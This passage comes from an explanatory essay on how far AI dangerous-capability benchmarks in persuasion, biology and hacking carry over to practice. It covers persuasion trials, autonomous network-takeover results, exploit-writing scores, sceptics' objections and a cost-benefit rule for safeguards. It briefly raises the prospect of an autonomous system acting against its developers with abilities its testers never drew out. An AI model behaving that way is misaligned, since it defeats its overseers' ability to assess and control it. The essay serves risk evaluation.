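| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three debaters spent two four-hour coaching sessions practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have said in their place. The coaching improved their results by about a point, which could be due to chance.

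In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after a chat. Chats with canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group. Chats with Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

Hackenburg and colleagues used ordinary leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, with no special training for the task. In the policy chats, they prompted the models to offer plenty of information, which earlier research had found most effective. The study can't show whether a developer had trained its model to persuade, but no developer is known to have claimed that. Persuasion is therefore the best example here of an untargeted ability that beats human experts after very little elicitation. A team that did train a model to persuade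 might make it more persuasive still, and the researchers are withholding most of the transcripts partly because someone could use them for such training.

Most of the AI's advantage came from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how much people changed their views, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Any test that compares AI and human arguments of equal length would therefore not measure the advantage AI has in a real chat.

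The experiments also probably overstate what AI would achieve outside them for other reasons. Participants had agreed to take part for pay and spent a median of 14 minutes on each policy conversation. Few voters would spend that long on a stranger's messages. Text chat probably suits AI better than it suits canvassers. In September 2026, a median of ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but the study did not test that.

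### Novices, experts and agents working alone

| Field | What the tests suggest | Closest measure of practice | What that measure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Models answer virology questions far better than experts | Novices perhaps 1.4 times as successful per laboratory task | 2026 models, trained users, getting materials |
| Hacking | Models solve most expert puzzles | Full takeover of a network in 6 of 10 attempts, and working exploits for real software | Active defenders |
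| Persuasion | Researchers test it directly on people | More opinion change than elite debaters, three times the donations of canvassers | People's limited attention, repeated contact |

The gap in these fields depends heavily on who has to act on the AI's output. In persuasion, the AI talks to the target directly, and a person only writes the prompt. In AISI's network, the agent carried out the attack itself. A novice in a laboratory has to ask the right question, recognise a bad answer and do the work by hand, and loses some of the model's potential help at each step.

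That makes novices a poor guide to experts. Experts already have the skills that novices lack and can discard bad suggestions, so they should be able to use more of the model's ability, but they also have less to gain. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall) describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory. This suggests that part of the loss in biology has little to do with inexperience. There seem to be no large trials of how much AI helps experts with dangerous work, and GovAI's researcher wants teams to start piloting them now. In hacking, the experience of curl and Palo Alto Networks shows that experts' gains can range from almost nothing to most of a year's work, depending partly on how thoroughly they had already searched.

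Agents that work alone avoid the losses that users introduce, and they are starting to appear in biology too. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on tasks that combine biology with programming, and finds that the leading models match or exceed human experts. In one check outside the benchmark, a laboratory robot successfully carried out a procedure written by an OpenAI model. In a larger, harmless example, GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 experiments that Ginkgo Bioworks ran in its automated laboratory, cutting the cost of making a protein by 40%, from $698 to $422 a gram (Buntz 2026, *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*).

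People still contributed a good deal to that result. They chose the problem and set the limits on the experiments. The biggest improvement came when they gave the model internet access and analysis tools and, at the same time, improved two of the biological ingredients. The project also needed an automated laboratory and its staff, which a lone attacker would not have. For now, only well-equipped organisations can have robots carry out an AI's experiments in place of an unskilled novice. An AI agent that attacks computers needs little more than model access and a network connection, which is one reason test results in hacking carry over to practice more readily than those in biology.

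## What a benchmark-to-practice gap says about dangerous capabilities

AI systems have repeatedly done worse in offices and software projects than their benchmark scores led people to expect. Whether it is reasonable to discount alarming results from hacking or biology tests by the same proportion depends on what caused those shortfalls and whether the same causes apply in hacking and biology.

### The case for marking alarming scores down

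In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people who judge AI by its benchmarks consistently overestimate its effect on the world. Their reason is that the easier a task is to measure, the less it resembles the complex work that makes up a profession. For example, GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam. They think we can learn remarkably little from this about whether it could practise law, because the exam mostly tests knowledge of the subject and leaves out skills that are much harder to test.

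The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do after they suspect sepsis.

A gap between benchmark scores and practical ability can arise even if developers don't tune their models for the test. Like other benchmarks, a hacking or biology test needs tasks that someone can specify exactly and score, so it will leave out much of the real work.

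Narayanan and Kapoor apply the point to persuasion. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, researchers had people talk to an AI, then asked some whether they believed a claim and let others donate a £20 bonus to charity. People lose nothing by believing a claim and often give to charity anyway, so Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the results bear on safety. They predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The later experiment in which Claude raised more money than professional canvassers doesn't refute this prediction, because it also involved small gifts to charity.

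The day after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* (2026) that the model had a much easier job than a real hacker. Anthropic had switched off sandboxing, a defence that confines an attacker's code to one part of the system. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Mythos Preview's 72% success rate at writing Firefox exploits came almost entirely from two bugs, both of which had since been fixed. When Anthropic removed them from the test, the rate fell to 4.4%.

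In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport says that developers can tune models to pass narrow tests. He suggests that Mythos Preview may be little more than Claude Opus 4.6 tuned for a handful of benchmarks. He would discount companies' claims almost entirely until someone independent has verified them.

The strongest version of the sceptical inference is about averages and doesn't accuse anyone of dishonesty. If all you know about a hacking test is that it is an AI benchmark, your best guess at how far its scores exceed performance in practice is the average excess on benchmarks that people have been able to check. Forecasters often reason this way, and it works well until they learn something that makes the particular case different. Anyone who rejects this estimate therefore has to name a difference between the hacking test and the checked benchmarks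 that would change it.

### What makes dangerous capabilities different

Companies may have less incentive to tune their systems for tests of dangerous capabilities. *Benchmarks of Progress vs Benchmarks of Peril* (Listwan, 2025), a project for a BlueDot Impact writing course, points out that most benchmarks cover commercially valuable skills such as programming and mathematics, so companies have good reason to optimise for them. Far fewer tests cover dangerous abilities such as deception or self-replication. If Listwan is right, scores on those tests should be less inflated, but they aren't necessarily too low.

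In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, argue that tests can set a lower limit on a model's ability but not an upper one. Their reason is that testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out everything the model can do. Their main example is the Naptime re-run of Meta's hacking test.

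They conclude that testers can rule out misuse only if they are better than attackers at finding a model's dangerous uses. Testers can probably outdo amateurs, but perhaps not the intelligence service of a large state. (Such a service may not need the model's help, unless the model offers something new or makes attacks much cheaper.)

However, a lower limit on a model's ability does not necessarily hold in practice. A model that solves 40% of a set of hacking tasks with the defences switched off can solve at least 40% of similar tasks under the same conditions, but it may solve far fewer against defended systems. Barnett and Thiergart accept that nobody knows how much of an ability carries over from one setting to another. Marcus's claim about real targets is therefore compatible with their claim about the model.

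Narayanan and Kapoor don't reject this half of the argument. Their 2026 paper with other researchers distinguishes average performance from best-case performance. A company choosing software wants to know how a typical attempt will go, while someone preparing for an attack wants to know what the model can do with enough money and help. Kapoor and colleagues say benchmarks are poorly suited to measuring best-case performance. They also want evaluators to report success rates per dollar and over many attempts.

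The two sides therefore differ mainly over whether, for a dangerous ability, real conditions take away more than better elicitation adds.

### A worked example

The accounting identity shows how much depends on the answer. In this invented example, every figure is a percentage of tasks.

| Case | Score | Inflation | Loss in practice | Elicitation shortfall | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline benchmark | 80 | 15 | 25 | 0 | 40 |
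| Dangerous capability, same loss | 40 | 0 | 25 | 20 | 35 |
| Dangerous capability, many attempts allowed | 40 | 0 | 5 | 20 | 55 |
| Dangerous capability, test has become a target | 40 | 15 | 25 | 0 | 0 |

The headline system achieves half its benchmark score in practice. A sceptic who also halves the dangerous-capability score, from 40 to 20, gets too low a figure. The true figure is 35 with the same loss in practice, and 55 if the task tolerates many failed attempts. Halving assumes that the dangerous-capability score is as inflated as the score on a test that companies compete on, although they may ignore the dangerous-capability test. It also leaves out how much a lack of tuning lowers the score.

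Another method is to apply only the headline system's percentage loss of genuine ability to the dangerous ability. With inflation removed, the headline system had 65 points of ability and lost 25 of them, or 38%, under real conditions. The dangerous ability is 60 points once the shortfall is included, and a 38% loss leaves 37. This is close to the 35 in the table, so it makes little difference here whether the loss is a fixed number of points or a share.

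The size of the shortfall matters much more. If it is 5 points instead of 20, the practice figure in the second row falls to 20, the same as the sceptic's estimate. Both values are plausible, since Naptime found a far larger shortfall and OpenAI's work on gpt-oss found only modest gains.

The sceptic is too generous in the last row. If developers have tuned for the dangerous test and testers have already drawn out everything the model can do, inflation and loss together use up all 40 points.

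Repeated attempts can recover most of the loss if failures are random. In the second row, the system completes 35 of the 60 tasks it is capable of, or 58%. If each of the 60 tasks has a 58% chance of success on every try, the chance of at least one success in three tries is 1 − 0.42³, or about 93%, and the system would complete about 56 tasks. But if real conditions block the same 25 tasks every time, for example because the attacker never gets access to the systems those tasks involve, a hundred tries will complete no more tasks than one try.

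### Where the discount carries over

Discounting benchmark scores is most justified where real conditions cause most of the drop in performance and trying again doesn't help. The obvious example in hacking is a defended network, where each failed attempt can alert the defenders. AISI's simulated networks had no defenders.

The Firefox test also gives sceptics a strong case. The 72% success rate is many times higher than the chance that Mythos Preview could exploit any given flaw in Firefox. The result still shows a real difference between models, since Opus 4.6 had the same two bugs available and succeeded less than 1% of the time. The ExploitGym results also show that the ability is not confined to two bugs. Even a 4.4% success rate can be enough for an attacker who can try many times, unless all the successes come from one or two remaining bugs.

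Laboratory work is another field where a large discount makes sense, at least for novices. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that much knowledge in organisations is tacit and unwritten, so an AI can't learn it passively. The same is true of much laboratory technique. A discount based on the randomised trial of novices is better than one based on programming, because the trial measured the loss in laboratory work itself, though only for the models of 2025.

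The discount also applies to a danger test that companies are trying to score well on. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at the network company Cisco, says that if every model scores 95% on the benchmarks, the companies may be training on them. Cisco had just built a private benchmark for its own security models because it had no better way to measure them. It is most reasonable to suspect companies that sell hacking ability to defenders of training on the benchmarks.

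A row of 95% scores can also mean that the test has become too easy. New tasks can show which explanation is right, as OpenAI's set of newly disclosed flaws did for Astra.

A test that is too easy can mislead sceptics as well. Newport cites a rise on a hacking benchmark from 66.6% for Opus 4.6 to 83.1% for Mythos Preview as solid but incremental progress. The scores appear to come from CyberGym, which Epoch AI considers essentially saturated, so there was little room for a larger lead. Other sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's release. Epoch AI found that several of those tests were nearly saturated too, and that some of the comparisons used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

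### Where it does not

Marcus's main complaint about time horizons is that they measure the length of task a model completes half the time. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026), he argues that the central problem with these systems is reliability, which a 50% success rate does not measure. He is right about many commercial uses. For example, a company can't let a system that is wrong half the time send answers straight to customers.

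One of his readers pointed out in the comments that a system that succeeds half the time can be extremely valuable when someone checks its work before using it, because the user can keep the successes and throw the rest away. An attacker who can test an exploit on their own copy of the software is in that position, so unreliability mostly means they spend more time and money.

Marcus also thinks that the techniques behind recent progress probably work best in fields such as coding and mathematics, where a program can formally check the result. He means this as a limit on how far progress will spread. But a program can check an exploit too, so by his account hacking should be one of the fields where progress is most real. He and the people he criticises disagree less about this than about how much it implies for general intelligence. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*,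 Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object that people confuse scores on gameable benchmarks with flexibility in the real world. Their objection is about general intelligence, and a model can lack that flexibility and still write exploits.

Much of the gap between benchmarks and practice comes from slow adoption, and some causes of slow adoption don't affect attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers had to prove each version safe before they could try it in harder conditions. Hospitals and airlines face similar limits, and regulators enforce many of them. A criminal doesn't need a regulator's approval and may not care whom a failed attempt harms. Criminals still have to learn new tools and change their habits, which takes time, but a few quick adopters can do a lot of damage even if most are slow.

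Narayanan and Kapoor would still say that harm depends on much more than ability. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes a long chain of causes between better AI and its effects on society, and holds that risks, like benefits, arise when people deploy it. A model that writes excellent phishing emails does little harm if mail filters catch them, and defenders can use AI to find flaws in their own software before attackers do. This is a good reason to expect less damage than a high hacking score might suggest, but it rests on an estimate of how well defenders will respond, which the score doesn't measure. Someone who lowers their estimate of the model's ability because of these defenses, and then lowers their estimate of the harm for the same reason, has counted the defenses twice.

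The gap also shrinks when an expert uses the model or an agent works alone, since a novice's mistakes no longer get in the way. Barnett and Thiergart think incomplete elicitation matters even more for an autonomous system that acts against its developers' wishes, since the system might use abilities that human testers never managed to draw out. Testers would then have to be better at elicitation than the system itself, not just better than human attackers.

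The dispute over small models shows how the sceptics' evidence can count against their conclusion. Newport relies on tests by the security company AISLE, in which cheap open-weight models recognised flaws that Anthropic had used to promote Mythos Preview. A reader replied by quoting AISLE's own report. AISLE had given the models the faulty code directly, often with hints, and it calls their results an upper limit on what they would achieve searching a whole program alone. AISLE also says in the report that a good scaffold would narrow the search in much the same way. A commenter on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog said that small models often report nonexistent flaws in code that has already been repaired.

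If AISLE is right about scaffolds, Mythos Preview is less special and the ability to find such flaws is much more widespread than people had thought, which is a reason for more concern about hacking. Newport cites Schneier as a sceptic for saying that nobody needs Mythos Preview to find the flaws it found. But in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, Schneier (2026) says that the urgency is "greater than ever" and wants people to prepare for attackers whose abilities "far outstrip their skills".

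### Can any result count against the argument?

A serious weakness of the asymmetry argument is that no test result could show it wrong if its supporters blame every low score on poor elicitation. Barnett and Thiergart's claim that testing cannot establish an upper limit on capabilities makes this easy to do, though the claim is true if "establish" means "prove". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the more careful claim that it is difficult to show with high confidence that a system can't do a dangerous task, because results depend heavily on the examples and prompts. Even without proof, a system's failure is good evidence that it can't do the task if the testers tried hard to get it to succeed.

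Poor elicitation can justify ignoring a low score, but it isn't evidence that the model has the ability. If the testers would have got the same score whether or not the model had the ability, the score is not evidence either way, and their estimate should stay where it was before the test. Similarly, a reader who follows Newport's advice and ignores a company's claim because nobody has verified it goes back to their earlier estimate, with no new reason to think the model is harmless.

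The argument is testable only if its supporters say in advance how large they think the shortfall is. The model in the worked example has a score of 40 and a supposed shortfall of 20. Other teams could test it with better tools, more attempts and fine-tuning, using a version that doesn't refuse. If three competent teams get 44, 46 and 46, a shortfall of 20 becomes hard to believe. Supporters also have to say in advance how much effort would be enough, because otherwise they can always ask for another team to try.

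Researchers could test for the asymmetry by comparing how much extra elicitation raises scores in different fields. The argument predicts larger gains on neglected tests of dangerous capabilities than on headline benchmarks. If the same effort raised a model's coding and hacking scores equally, both would be underestimates and there would be no asymmetry. Astra's 37-point gain on ARC-AGI-3 from a change of scaffold already counts somewhat against the argument, because companies give that test a lot of attention. Supporters can reply that OpenAI soon fixed the problem and that shortfalls on neglected tests should last longer, which researchers could also check.

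The claim about inflation can also be tested. If scores on a hacking test that nobody had set out to tune for fell as far on fresh tasks as coding scores do, the sceptics would be right to apply the whole discount.

Open-weight models allow another check, because anyone can work on them for as long as they like. If a model has been public for a year and researchers offered a large reward have not raised its score far above the published one, the original testers probably didn't miss much. A mere lack of reported improvements would be weaker evidence, since criminals who succeeded would have no reason to publish.

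Sceptics also have an obligation to say what evidence would change their minds. A commenter on the forum post told its author that he was applying more rigour to the case for rapid progress than to the case against it, and asked what research would ever convince him. A sceptic who discounts every high score because it comes from a benchmark, and every real attack because somebody set it up, has also made their view impossible to refute. Sceptics could reasonably accept as evidence a case where independent testers used a model to break into a defended system through flaws disclosed after the model was trained, though this would be weak evidence about capabilities in biology.

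### Evidence and caution

Underestimating a dangerous ability is worse than overestimating it. A company that underestimates the ability may release the model without safeguards, while a company that overestimates it annoys some customers and delays some useful work. People often defend the asymmetry argument by citing this difference. The difference is a good reason to apply safeguards before the evidence is conclusive, but it isn't evidence that the model has the ability.

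A simple rule keeps the two apart. Let p be the probability that the model has the ability, H the harm that safeguards would prevent if it does, and C the cost of the safeguards. They are worth having when

> p × H > C, or p > C / H

If the harm is 50 times the cost of the safeguards, a company should apply them whenever p is above 2%. A company that thinks the probability is 5% should therefore apply them and still report 5%. If its testers report 20% to be cautious, and its managers then apply a rule that already accounts for the size of the harm, the company has counted the caution twice. Later forecasts of attacks based on the 20% will also be wrong. In the worked example, a cautious company could reasonably prepare for 55 while reporting a best estimate of 35.

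Overestimating a model's capabilities may also do more harm than it appears to. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if developers make their models useless for finding security flaws, defenders lose a valuable tool while determined attackers train their own models. If this made the safeguards ten times as harmful, the probability needed to justify them would rise from 2% to 20%, and a 5% probability would no longer be enough. Two people who agree on what a model can do can therefore still disagree about restricting it, because they differ on how much harm the safeguards do.

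More measurement can reduce uncertainty about an existing model, unlike uncertainty about events such as wars. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course or it wasn't, and further observations settled the question. Testing a model is harder than tracking an asteroid, but a company that applies safeguards because it is unsure still has good reason to pay for a better test, which could show that the safeguards are unnecessary or too weak.
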